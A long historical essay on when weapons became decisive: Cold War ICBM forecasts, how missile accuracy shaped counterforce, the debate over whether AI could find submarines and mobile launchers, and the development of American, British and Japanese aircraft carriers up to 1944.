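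People often mock Bush for this, and some of the mockery is unfair. He was right about the engineering of 1945, and he identified the need for precision as what made the weapon impossible. But he failed to ask what would happen if the bomb changed. He had less excuse than most, because in September 1944 he and the chemist James Conant had warned the Secretary of War that a hydrogen bomb, vastly more powerful than the fission bomb, might follow. Bush knew about both the future warhead and the rocket but seems never to have connected them in public.

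Theodore von Kármán, who led the Air Force's scientific survey of 1945, guessed the timing of the long-range ballistic missile well. *USAF's Ballistic Missiles* (Schwiebert, 1964) reports that his group expected it in a decade or two, with winged, air-breathing missiles as a step toward it. One of those winged missiles, Navaho, did supply the engines for the ballistic missile, though historians often treat the group's advice as a blunder because Navaho never entered service and another, Snark, was a poor weapon.

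The later forecasts were narrower and had more calculation behind them:

| Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Millikan's group, December 1952: Convair's date of 1962 for a prototype is the earliest possible | First flights in 1957 |
| Von Neumann and Teller, March 1953: one megaton in under a ton by 1960 | The W49 of 1958 yielded about 1.4 megatons and weighed about 1,600 pounds |
| Augenstein, February 1954: a valuable missile in service before 1960 | On alert in October 1959 |
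| Tea Pot Committee, February 1954: in service in six to eight years | Five years and eight months |

Nearly all the wrong forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had served on both Millikan's group and the Tea Pot Committee, later told the president's science adviser in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian* that progress had been faster than anyone expected in 1953 and 1954. The committee's forecast also helped bring about the progress it predicted, because it released the money. A warning time measured from 1954 therefore partly reflects how fast a well-funded programme can go.

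### Why the Air Force did not start sooner

Edmund Beard gave the older explanation in *Developing the ICBM* (1976). He argued that the United States could have had its missile "considerably earlier" and that Air Force officers delayed it because they were attached to piloted aircraft. Robert Perry, who wrote on the subject for the Air Force and RAND, made much the same criticism. Both were writing after Sputnik, when Americans widely believed they had lost a race.

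Gainor replies that the Air Force's critics judge it with hindsight. He finds that the two countries began their intercontinental missiles at about the same time, in the spring of 1954, and flew them three years later, so the Soviets had no long head start to blame on the Air Force. Before 1952, the planned missile's warhead was too weak to make up for its poor accuracy, its rocket was too large, and no one had proven a way to bring the warhead back through the atmosphere.

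Pilots were not the only sceptics. Schwiebert writes that General John Sessums urged a panel of the Scientific Advisory Board to support a stronger ballistic missile programme in 1950 and was "laughed out of the room". The scientists agreed that no available material could survive re-entry, so they asked him whether he was trying to sell them a meteorite. Schwiebert was the Air Force's historian and was writing in a magazine friendly to the service, so he had reason to spread the blame. But civilian experts on the Defense Department's Guided Missiles Committee also voted unanimously for more study of Atlas in August 1952.

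Politicians wanted other missiles first, because after the Soviet atomic test of 1949 the pressing danger was a Soviet bomber. President Truman told K. T. Keller, the car executive he put in charge of missiles in 1950, to produce something that would "knock the enemy airplanes out of the skies". Keller did so with the Army's Nike anti-aircraft missile, which entered service two years early. Gainor, using Hughes's term, describes air defence as the reverse salient that the government had decided to fix.

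However, Gainor's own chapters contain some of the best evidence for Beard's view. The Air Force's research command tried to speed up Atlas as soon as Convair finished its study in September 1951, but the headquarters staff refused. Even after Mike, the staff kept to a slow budget and gave Atlas a low priority. They did not approve a development plan until October 1953, eleven months after the test. The top commanders backed Gardner in March 1954 partly because they feared the Army would otherwise take the missile.

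Beard could also say that the obstacles lasted because nobody paid to remove them. Once the money came, engineers solved the rocket, guidance and re-entry problems in five years. That argument is strong for everything except the warhead. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb only in 1951, and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for it, so more enthusiasm in the Air Force would not have produced it sooner.

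Foot-dragging probably delayed the missile by one to two years. Two and a half years passed between Convair's study and the order to proceed, but a crash programme in the autumn of 1951 would have started on the million-pound missile, and its engineers would have had to redesign it after the Castle tests or finish with something like the R-7. Gainor's argument is well supported for the years up to 1952, and Beard's complaint fits the sixteen months after the Mike test.

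Beard and Gainor also disagree about what ended the delay. Beard gives most of the credit to President Eisenhower's reorganisation of the Defense Department, while Gainor gives it to the bomb. The reorganisation helped, since it brought in Gardner, and in 1955 the Air Force cut the number of authorities reviewing missile decisions from 42 to 10. But Gardner's new committee would have had nothing to recommend without the warhead forecast.

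### Decisive against whom

By 1959 the United States had well over a thousand jet bombers able to carry nuclear weapons, and three launch pads for the Atlas missile. Bombers could already destroy Soviet cities, but the missile removed the defender's two protections, time to respond and the ability to intercept the attack. Even new anti-aircraft missiles such as Nike could not stop it.

Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, accepted only part of this. He called a reliable and accurate intercontinental missile that could launch instantly "the ultimate weapon", but in 1955 he saw early missiles as useful mainly for their "political and psychological value" and for helping bombers get through. Neufeld notes that LeMay did not believe missiles alone could destroy the whole list of targets. His command gave him an interest in saying so, but he was right about the handful of missiles in service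 in 1959.

No country has ever fired an intercontinental missile in war, so Hundley's usual test, proof in battle, cannot be applied. (Ukraine at first described the missile that hit Dnipro in November 2024 as intercontinental, but American officials identified it as a Russian intermediate-range weapon.) The claim that the missile deters attack rests on the absence of attacks, but there were also none in the ten years when both sides had atomic bombs and only aircraft to carry them.

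The better evidence is how the armed forces responded. Both countries spent enormous sums on missile defences that would have done little against a large attack. By the late 1960s both relied mainly on missiles to deliver nuclear weapons, though the Americans kept their bombers as well. Bombers were vulnerable on the ground, because a one-megaton warhead exploding two miles from an airfield would wreck the aircraft on it. On 1 October 1957, three days before the launch of Sputnik and two years before the first Atlas missile went on alert, Strategic Air Command began keeping some of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes.

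## Accuracy and the ability to destroy an enemy's missiles

The Atlas missile of 1959 could destroy a city or the bombers on an airfield, but it had almost no chance of destroying a missile in a concrete silo. During the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union moved most of their long-range missiles into silos. A warhead has to explode very close to a silo to destroy it, so the two missile forces could not seriously threaten each other until one component, guidance, became much better. By the 1980s guidance had improved that much, and most warheads had become smaller.

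Planners call cities and industry *countervalue* targets, and an enemy's armed forces, above all its nuclear weapons, *counterforce* targets. A few warheads can devastate a country's cities, but an attack meant to disarm the enemy has to destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons, because the enemy can fire any that survive at the attacker's cities.

### How accuracy beats explosive power

The formula that gave the Atlas its chance against a city works for a silo too. It needs only the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads land, and the lethal radius (LR), the distance within which the explosion destroys the target:

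P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 50 percent, which follows from the definition of CEP. Because the ratio is squared, the chance of survival falls quickly as accuracy improves. The table uses a lethal radius of 300 metres and starts from a CEP of two nautical miles, which the Tea Pot Committee was willing to accept in 1954.

| CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys the silo | Silos surviving out of 1,000, one warhead each |
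| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,700 m (2 nautical miles) | 0.5% | 995 |
| 600 m | 16% | 841 |
| 300 m | 50% | 500 |
| 150 m | 94% | 63 |
| 100 m | 99.8% | 2 |

Halving the CEP from 300 to 150 metres raises the chance of destroying the target from 50 to about 94 percent. To get the same result with a bigger explosion instead, the attacker would have to double the lethal radius to 600 metres. By the cube-root rule, that takes a warhead eight times as powerful.

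The formula is a good approximation, although it assumes that every missile works and that a warhead always destroys a silo within its lethal radius and never one outside it.

Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, combines yield and accuracy in one number, *lethality*, which is the yield in megatons raised to the power 2/3, divided by the square of the CEP in nautical miles. He mistakenly writes that halving the CEP increases lethality eightfold. His formula gives a fourfold increase, and achieving the same increase by raising the yield alone would take eight times the yield.

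The defender can answer by building stronger silos. Engineers measure a silo's hardness by the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). Leitenberg gives these figures, the last column being for the Mk12A, a warhead on the American Minuteman missile:

| Silo hardness | Lethality needed for a 95% chance | Chance for one Mk12A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 psi | 39 | 96.8% |
| 1,000 psi | 92 | 76.6% |
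| 2,000 psi | 150 | 59% |
| 10,000 psi | 453 | 26% |

A one-megaton warhead with a CEP of two nautical miles has a lethality of 0.25. That gives it about a 2 percent chance of destroying a 300-psi silo, compared with 92 percent against a city.

Hardening silos helped a great deal in the 1970s, but it gains the defender little once the attacker can keep improving his guidance. Making a silo 33 times harder, from 300 to 10,000 psi, raises the required lethality less than twelvefold, and an attacker can make that up by cutting the CEP by a factor of 3.4. In *Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Their Role in Future Nuclear Forces*, a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study, Evans and Schwalbe (2017) concluded that harder American silos would bring major benefits only until an enemy's CEP fell below 150 feet, or about 46 metres, after which the benefits would decline rapidly.

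### Who wanted accurate missiles

By public estimates, the CEP of American land-based missiles fell from about two kilometres for the first Minuteman in 1962 to around 200 metres for the improved Minuteman III at the end of the 1970s, and to about 100 metres for the MX in 1986. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that this improvement came from engineers, officers and politicians who pushed for accuracy against people who thought it impossible, unnecessary or dangerous, and was not a natural result of technical progress.

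The early opposition to inertial guidance came from physicists. An inertial system uses gyroscopes to keep track of direction and accelerometers to measure changes in motion, and a computer adds up those changes to find the missile's speed and position. But an accelerometer cannot distinguish acceleration from gravity, so the system has to keep track of which way is down as it moves over the curved earth. In the late 1940s the physicist George Gamow ridiculed the idea that anyone could solve this problem. Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought he could, and in 1953 his laboratory's equipment navigated a bomber from Massachusetts to Los Angeles without outside signals. According to MacKenzie, Draper was equally good at improving accuracy and at creating demand for it.

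Rivalry with the Navy also gave the Air Force a reason to stress the ability to hit small, hardened military targets. The Navy's Polaris missile, which went to sea in 1960, could destroy cities from a submarine that nobody could find, but it could not hit such targets. For years the Navy's missile office put less weight on accuracy because threatening cities did not require much of it.

Around 1970 the Senate opposed improvements that would let Minuteman destroy Soviet silos. Senators feared that a country expecting to lose its missiles in a surprise attack would be tempted to fire them early in a crisis. A *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in the Congressional Record describes how Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reopened the question in January 1974 by asking for more accurate missiles and larger warheads. He largely got his way. The Navy eventually changed its mind too, and its Trident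 II missile of 1990 was nearly as accurate as the MX.

MacKenzie's best evidence comes from airlines. They bought inertial navigation from the same industry, but once it was accurate to about a nautical mile per hour of flight, they asked for lower cost and better reliability instead, and accuracy more or less stopped improving. The obvious counter-argument is that the Soviet Union also built accurate missiles. Leitenberg infers from the performance of its newest missiles that its research effort was equivalent to the American one. MacKenzie can reply that each side chose to respond to the other, although that choice was hard to avoid.

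Leitenberg also reports that American nuclear target plans had been essentially counterforce since the early 1950s, so planners wanted this ability long before missiles could provide it. The task also became harder. An unprotected missile on the surface in 1960 was vulnerable even to an inaccurate warhead, but Leitenberg argues that the United States lost much of its counterforce ability in the 1970s because the Soviets built more missiles and hardened them.

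It was also hard to know how accurate the missiles were. The United States tested them by firing from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics suspected that small differences in gravity along the unfamiliar path could shift every warhead in the same direction, an error that the CEP does not capture. MacKenzie found that people who managed or relied on the missiles were the most confident in the figures, while those who had built the guidance systems knew more about what could go wrong.

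These doubts mattered because a disarming strike leaves little room for error. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a secret American study from 1983 which found that the new MX might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, on generous assumptions. If one warhead were aimed at each silo, with a 94 percent chance of destroying it, about 87 missiles would survive, and the largest Soviet type carried ten warheads. Soviet missile submarines would have remained even if the attack had destroyed every silo.

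### From 9 percent to 90 percent

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that accuracy has changed the nuclear balance, and that new technology is undermining both ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening them and hiding them. They summarised the article in an International Security policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. They put the chance at about 90 percent by 2017.

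If yield had stayed the same, the formula implies that the CEP would have had to fall by a factor of about five. In practice, accuracy was not the only factor. Some submarine warheads have a newer fuze. If a warhead is about to overfly its target, the fuze sets it off above the silo instead of letting it land too far beyond. This raises the chance of destroying the silo even if the missile's accuracy does not change.

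Firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would have left 182 intact in 1985 and would leave 20 today. Firing two at each would now leave about two. Cold War planners doubted they could use two because of *fratricide*, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains the article's answer that fratricide is a problem only when a warhead explodes and misses. With modern accuracy, most remaining failures are missiles that never arrive, and those don't interfere with a second warhead. Accurate missiles can also carry smaller warheads and explode them high enough to create little fallout, which would kill far fewer civilians and might make a strike more tempting.

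This argument has held up well for silos, and most of the objections concern weapons based elsewhere. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), a published exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. Ludvik points out that the evidence on submarines comes from the Cold War, when the US Navy tracked noisier Soviet boats, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing the present situation. Lieber and Press modelled how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but they admit in a footnote that the result does not transfer directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

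Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimates that between about 450 and 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American attack. Lieber and Press (2016) partly concede this point in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, where they write that many countries could make their forces much more survivable with enough time and motivation. Their stronger claim is that survival now takes effort, and that smaller nuclear powers may not manage it.

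### The component still missing

An attacker with accurate missiles still has to find the targets that move. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers are easy to destroy once located, so the main obstacle to a disarming strike is locating all of them at the same moment. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently. The chance of sinking all ten is only 60 percent, and a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

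In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked in *Foreign Affairs* whether AI could supply this component. They doubt it, and explained why in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mostly by sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could help by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes. But navies would respond with jamming and with decoys that play recordings of submarines.

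Finding truck-mounted launchers looks like a better problem for AI. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and governments have plenty of pictures of the launchers, some of them from parades. Software that narrowed down where a launcher might be would reduce the area an attacker had to bombard, perhaps by orders of magnitude. But the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's, such as hanging netting over roads, building fake launchers or driving the real ones faster.

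Winter-Levy's strongest point is probably that nobody can rehearse the attack. A country can test one missile, but it cannot test whether it can find every submarine on a given day. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The doubts about missile accuracy that MacKenzie described seem milder than these.

More worried writers tend to think progress could outpace these responses. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. This is a thought experiment, and they say they avoid predicting timelines, but it shows how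 poorly a submarine designed to serve for decades would suit a world where sensing improved that quickly.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) lists what a disarming attacker must do at the same time: keep the enemy from launching on warning, destroy the silos, find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that cost has been the main obstacle. He forecasts that by the mid-2030s, AI that does most of the engineering could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, so a country with a large lead could afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines and underwater drones to follow them.

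Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold cut is weak. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that for nothing, total costs would fall by between half and about two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of building the rockets to fall by at least two-thirds. Pimpale argues that it could, because the price of many parts is mostly engineering and testing. His example is a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing and can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. His argument is plausible for some parts, but he does not show that it holds for a whole rocket or satellite. His detection methods also have limits, since radar picks up wakes only in certain conditions and the lasers need clear weather.

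Pimpale gives a better answer to the problem of hidden launchers in his longer essay. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison and most missile submarines are in port, so an attacker who struck without warning would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Missile defence would then have to stop any missiles launched by the survivors. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of success, which would stop about 24 warheads on average if each were fired at a different warhead. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. But a rival would notice a project of that size and could respond by sending more submarines to sea and dispersing its launchers.

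Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to build the whole system, and Lalwani agrees that a sudden leap in AI could change the calculation. Netting and decoys can be put in place in less time than that, but a new class of submarine can't be built that quickly. Pimpale also expects trouble before any such system is finished, because governments that merely believed a rival was getting close would have reason to build more warheads and to rely more heavily on launching at the first warning.

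## Aircraft carriers from 1910 to 1944

Navies first took aircraft to sea to look for enemy ships and to report where their own battleships' shells were landing. The aircraft carrier, a ship with a flat deck where aircraft can take off and land, was at first only one of several ways to carry them. In 1941 and 1942 carrier aircraft sank battleships and other carriers, sometimes from more than 150 miles away, but carriers could rarely stop similar attacks on themselves. By 1944 American carriers could stop them, using components that the earlier strikes had not needed.

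### The components

| Component | First demonstration | Ready date | What happened in the ready year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight deck and arresting gear | 1911 | 1926 | The US Navy counts its first carrier as an operational ship |
| Launching many aircraft together | 1926 | 1928 | 35 aircraft leave one small deck in seven minutes |
| Aircraft with useful bombs and torpedoes | 1915 | 1937 | Carrier bombers carry a 1,000-pound bomb or a torpedo |
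| Refuelling large ships at sea | 1917 | 1939 | A carrier takes on fuel from a moving tanker |
| Air-search radar on ships | 1937 | 1940 | American carriers begin to receive radar |
| Radio and fighter direction | 1940 | 1943 | Better radios and a common doctrine reach the Pacific Fleet |
| Combat information centre | 1942 | 1943 | The new Essex-class carriers go into combat with one |

Eugene Ely, a civilian pilot, flew off an American cruiser in 1910 and landed on another in January 1911, where ropes across a temporary deck stopped his aeroplane. According to Defense Media Network, the landing impressed senior officers, but they thought decks at both ends of a ship took up too much space. The Navy worked on catapults and seaplanes instead.

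The aircraft are harder to date than the other components. British pilots dropped torpedoes on Turkish ships in 1915, but van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, judges that the bombs of the 1920s could not sink a large warship and that naval aircraft could not have carried any that could. Torpedoes could sink one, but the pilot had to fly low and straight towards the ship's guns. The 1937 date comes from the bomb loads listed in the Naval War College's *The Employment of Aviation in Naval Warfare* (1937), a pamphlet for its students. If the aircraft also had to be able to survive the attack, the date would be around 1941.

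American tankers refuelled destroyers in mid-Atlantic in 1917, and in 1939 the Navy tried refuelling the carrier Saratoga at sea. The Naval History and Heritage Command credits advances in supply at sea with making the wartime fleet more mobile.

### War games and a converted coal ship

The United States Navy began working out how to use carriers before it had any capable ones. In the early 1920s, officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, fought simulated battles under written rules about speeds, hits and damage. The college's president, Admiral William Sims, wanted those rules tied to real data, so his staff wrote regularly to aviators and to the Bureau of Aeronautics, which the Navy had founded in 1921 under Rear Admiral William Moffett.

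According to Van Tol, the players learned that a carrier's striking power comes in pulses, because its aircraft leave together and cannot attack again until they have returned for fuel and bombs. The number of aircraft in the air at once therefore matters more than the number the ship carries. The players also learned to strike first and to target the enemy's carriers, since a carrier with a wrecked deck cannot launch a second pulse or recover the first. By 1923 the Navy was using the games to plan exercises at sea and to design ships.

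In 1925 Moffett sent Captain Joseph Reeves, who ran the college's tactics department, to command the carrier Langley and test these ideas. Langley was a small, slow, converted coal ship that the Navy considered an experiment. *Incubate Innovation* (Mayer, 2019) reports that her officers doubted she could safely carry more than 12 aircraft.

The limit came from how crews handled landings. If they lowered each aircraft to the hangar before the next could land, recovering a large group took so long that the last pilots might run out of fuel. Reeves realised that a landing did not need the whole deck, so his crews pushed each aircraft forward and parked it behind a barrier, which protected it if the next one failed to stop. According to the specialist blog Naval Gazing (2025), Reeves and his second-in-command, John Towers, also split the deck crew into teams, each with its own job and shirt colour,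 a system the Navy still uses.

Langley's capacity rose to at least 42 aircraft. In 1928 she launched 35 of them in seven minutes, or one every 12 seconds. At one launch a minute, the first pilot would have circled for more than half an hour waiting for the others, burning fuel he needed for the attack.

Reeves had invented almost no hardware. His methods mattered much more once the Navy had bigger ships, which it got partly by accident. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped work on two large battle cruisers, and the United States negotiated the right to finish them as carriers. Lexington and Saratoga joined the fleet in late 1927. They were faster than any other ship in the Navy, and with Reeves's methods each could carry more than 80 aircraft.

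### The attack on the Panama Canal

Every year the Navy held a large exercise called a fleet problem. In the January 1929 exercise, Reeves, by now a rear admiral, took Saratoga away from the battleships, slipped past the defending fleet and launched 83 aircraft in a simulated attack on the Panama Canal. The attack surprised the defenders, but umpires then ruled that the defenders had sunk Saratoga several times over.

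Mayer stresses that admirals such as Henry Wiley and William Pratt praised the attack, despite protests from some battleship officers. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, finds that the official reports were more cautious and covered operational shortcomings at length, with little about strategy. He describes a similar reaction in 1932, when carrier aircraft made a mock attack on Pearl Harbor. Both accounts could be true, and the caution was reasonable. The exercise tested whether a carrier could get within range and launch, but the umpires had to guess what the bombs would have done. Saratoga's fate was another reason for caution.

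Van Tol notes that the Navy did little work on using several carriers together after the fleet problems of 1929 to 1931. It had too few carriers to practise with, but it could still have studied the problem in war games. He found no record of multi-carrier games at Newport in the 1930s either, and calls this puzzling because Reeves commanded the whole US Fleet in the middle of the decade and could have asked for them.

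### What officers expected

Between 1915 and 1917, Henry Mustin, who ran the Navy's flight school, proposed using carriers to strike both ships and targets on land. Few senior officers went that far. In the early 1920s the General Board, the Navy's council of senior officers, thought it "the height of unwisdom" for a sea power to stake its practice on "mere theories" about untried weapons. The board was not hostile to aircraft, which it had called an essential arm of the fleet in 1919.

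Public statements are a poor guide to what some of these men believed. When Moffett testified to Congress in 1928, he emphasized how aircraft could scout and spot for battleships, and mentioned raids second. Mayer reports that some historians think Moffett played down the carrier's offensive power to avoid alarming the battleship admirals.

The War College pamphlet of 1937 is a better record because it was a restricted document, written to teach officers what to expect. Much of it held up well:

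| Judgement in 1937 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A carrier's chief value is its power to attack, and enemy carriers should be an early target | True of all four carrier battles of 1942 |
| The fleet may lose most of its carriers before the main battle | Four of the seven American carriers of December 1941 had sunk by the end of October 1942 |
| Torpedo planes are highly vulnerable as they approach | American carriers sent 41 to attack the Japanese fleet at Midway, and only a handful returned |
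| Bombers will probably get through unless the fleet has advance warning | They usually did until 1943 |

The pamphlet was wrong about what would follow. It still expected a battle between surface ships, and thought one of the main uses of aircraft would be to slow the enemy so that the fleet could catch him. It calculated that 1,200 aircraft would be needed to carry as many large bombs in one flight as a battleship carried large shells. This comparison understates the value of aircraft, because they could reach an enemy 150 miles away and no shell could. On the much-argued question of how much damage a squadron or two could do to a battleship, the pamphlet said, "Very frankly, no one knows the answer." It admitted that even its own rules for war games were a rough average of several officers' estimates.

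Aviators as well as battleship officers had doubts about carriers. Ernest King was a qualified pilot who had commanded Lexington, yet Jones reports that his 1939 guidance warned against using carriers for sustained strikes and stressed how limited they were while launching and recovering aircraft. By 1940, according to Mayer, opinion had moved towards a balanced fleet in which neither carriers nor battleships came first. Hundley writes that many American admirals seriously doubted the power of carrier aviation until the battle of Midway in June 1942. Some of those doubts were prejudice, but King worried that carriers could not protect themselves, and the battles of 1942 largely proved him right.

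### Britain's early lead

Britain had the first carriers. The Royal Navy raided the German coast with ship-borne seaplanes in December 1914, and in 1918 it completed Argus, the first ship with a clear flight deck from end to end. Britain sent its carrier designs to Washington in 1917 and lent the US Navy a naval architect, Stanley Goodall, whose work shaped the first American plans.

In April 1918 the new Royal Air Force took over the Navy's aircraft and most of its pilots. Van Tol thinks this did lasting harm. Officers who might have become the British equivalents of Moffett and Reeves now belonged to a service that promoted believers in strategic bombing. The air force also opposed larger air groups on carriers, since it would have had to give up aircraft to fill them. The Navy did not regain full control until 1939. Illustrious, which entered service in 1940 with an armoured deck, was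 designed for 36 aircraft, fewer than Reeves had fitted on Langley.

The air force was only partly to blame. Van Tol himself doubts that the Royal Navy could have escaped its technical problems even with the right ideas, because it had no money to replace its small early carriers, which limited the aircraft and tactics it could try. He also thinks the Navy's officers were too sure that the purpose of aircraft was to find the enemy and help the guns hit their targets.

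Yet 21 slow, old biplanes from Illustrious were enough to put three battleships out of action in November 1940, when they attacked the Italian fleet at night in Taranto harbour. The Royal Navy also pioneered *fighter direction*, guiding fighters by radio towards attackers the pilots could not yet see. ETHW's *The Beginnings of Naval Fighter Direction*, on a history site run by engineering societies, describes its start in the Norwegian campaign of 1940. Eight British warships had radar, but the carrier Ark Royal did not. Her air signals officer, Charles Coke, plotted reports from other ships and passed directions to the fighters. The British were fighting within reach of German airfields, so they needed this defence before the Americans did.

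### Japan masses its carriers

Defense Media Network describes Japan's Hosho, completed in 1922, as the first warship designed as a carrier. In the 1930s the Japanese and American navies had about the same number of carriers, and both usually operated them singly or in pairs. In April 1941 Japan put its large carriers under one command, the First Air Fleet. On 7 December six of them launched about 350 aircraft at Pearl Harbor in two waves and sank four battleships.

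The players in the American war games had little chance of predicting this. They knew so little about Japanese naval aviation that, according to van Tol, they usually gave the Japanese side the same characteristics as their own navy.

Japan's new torpedo bombers and dive bombers entered service between 1937 and 1940. In the months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, crews practised refuelling large ships in rough seas, and engineers added wooden fins to torpedoes so that they would run in the harbour's shallow water. Japan combined these parts into a new weapon by putting six carriers under one commander.

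The Japanese carriers had no radar, and grouping them together made this more dangerous. At Midway their fighters were flying low, chasing American torpedo planes, when dive bombers arrived overhead. Lookouts saw the bombers too late, and three of the four carriers were burning within minutes.

### Radar without a method, 1942

The four carrier battles of 1942 were the Coral Sea in May, Midway in June, the Eastern Solomons in August and Santa Cruz in October. Japan lost six carriers in these battles and the United States lost three. A submarine sank a fourth American carrier, Wasp, in September. American carriers had radar in all four battles, but Japanese aircraft still got through to at least one carrier each time.

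In principle, radar gave a carrier enough warning to get its fighters up to meet an attack. Attackers flying at 180 knots covered three nautical miles a minute, so the ship had less than seven minutes if lookouts spotted them at 20 miles, but 33 minutes if radar detected them at 100. A Wildcat, the Navy's main fighter that year, needed roughly ten minutes to climb to the height from which dive bombers attacked.

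The information was hard to use. On the early American set, called CXAM, an operator turned the aerial by hand and watched for a blip on a line, which gave him the range of one target in one direction. Someone else had to draw each report on a chart, work out the course and call the fighters by radio. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the early "radar plot" rooms had no plotting tables or map-like radar screens, and no space for them. The Command rates fighter direction at the Coral Sea and Midway as limited and "somewhat ineffective". The radar could not measure height well, so directors often sent fighters in too low. Secrecy made things worse because, according to ETHW's *The CXAM Goes to War*, the few who understood radar could not tell anyone else what it was for, and bridge officers struggled to believe reports of aircraft more than 100 miles away.

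The defence could work against a small attack. On 20 February 1942 Lexington's radar picked up 17 Japanese bombers approaching in two groups without fighter escort. Her fighters destroyed nearly all of them, and only two got home. At Santa Cruz in October, the same equipment failed against about a hundred aircraft, which came with escorts and from several directions. American fighters were in the wrong places, and the carrier Hornet was lost.

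### Learning to defend the fleet, 1943 to 1944

Jones describes the officers who pushed for this response. Osborne Hardison, who had captained Enterprise at Santa Cruz, wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine". Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman drafted principles for running several carriers in one tight formation, with coordinated launches and landings and a standard way of directing fighters. Vice Admiral Frank Jack Fletcher argued against spreading carriers out. In March 1943 King's staff sent out two bulletins analysing the previous autumn's battles. That spring the Navy still had no definitive guidance on multi-carrier formations or fighter patrols.

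In mid-1943 the Pacific Fleet issued a common doctrine, PAC-10, which let commanders move a carrier from one group to another without writing new instructions. In the same months, fighters got transponders that identified them to radar as friendly. They also got four-channel VHF radios, so directors no longer had to crowd onto one frequency. Ships got a new type of radar display that showed a map of the sky around them.

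These reports came together in a room called the combat information centre. ETHW's *The Gilbert and Marshall Islands* describes the version on the Essex-class carriers. Each ship had two air-search radars in case one failed, and screens around the room could show the picture from either. A director could guide an interception from a plotting board or directly from a screen. The designers copied two British practices, a separate plot for fighter direction and transparent boards lit from the edge. The American and British navies had hidden their advances from each other between the wars and resumed close contact only in the winter of 1940–41, according to *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011).

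Ships kept changing their practice until the end of the war. The U.S. Navy's *CIC Manual*, which set out the method for the whole fleet, is dated 7 July 1945, less than six weeks before Japan announced its surrender.

Meanwhile American shipyards were building carriers. Hone and colleagues count 17 new large carriers, eight light ones and 77 small escort carriers by the end of the war. The fast carriers formed Task Force 58 under Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher in January 1944. In February it raided Truk, Japan's main base in the central Pacific, and destroyed about 250 aircraft, most of them on the ground. Its defence was still weak at night, and a single Japanese aircraft torpedoed the carrier Intrepid that night.

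The large test came in the Philippine Sea on 19 June 1944, when nine Japanese carriers launched more than 300 aircraft in four raids against 15 American carriers. Radar detected the first raid about 150 miles away. Mitscher's ships cleared their decks and launched every available fighter, and fighter directors sent them to meet the attackers well short of the carriers. Japan lost about two-thirds of the raiding aircraft and sank no ships.

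The Americans had other advantages besides radar direction. They had far more fighters, and their new Hellcat was better than anything the Japanese were flying. Many Japanese pilots had only a few months' training, which Jones blames on a narrow training system that could not replace the experts lost in 1942 and after. The first raid also circled for several minutes to regroup, which gave the defenders time to climb. But without radar, a fleet would have had to keep hundreds of fighters in the air all day, in every direction, to get the same result. The defence was decisive only against pilots who intended to return. In October 1944 Japanese pilots began deliberately crashing into ships, and although they sank none of the large carriers, they put several out of action for months.

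### One arrival date or two

No single date marks the carrier's arrival as a combined system. The last components in the table were ready in 1943, but American carriers had already won at Midway in 1942. Dating the arrival to 1941 would understate the importance of radar and the combat information centre. In 1942 American admirals took their carriers within range of enemy airfields only briefly and nervously, whereas by 1944 Task Force 58 could stay there for days.

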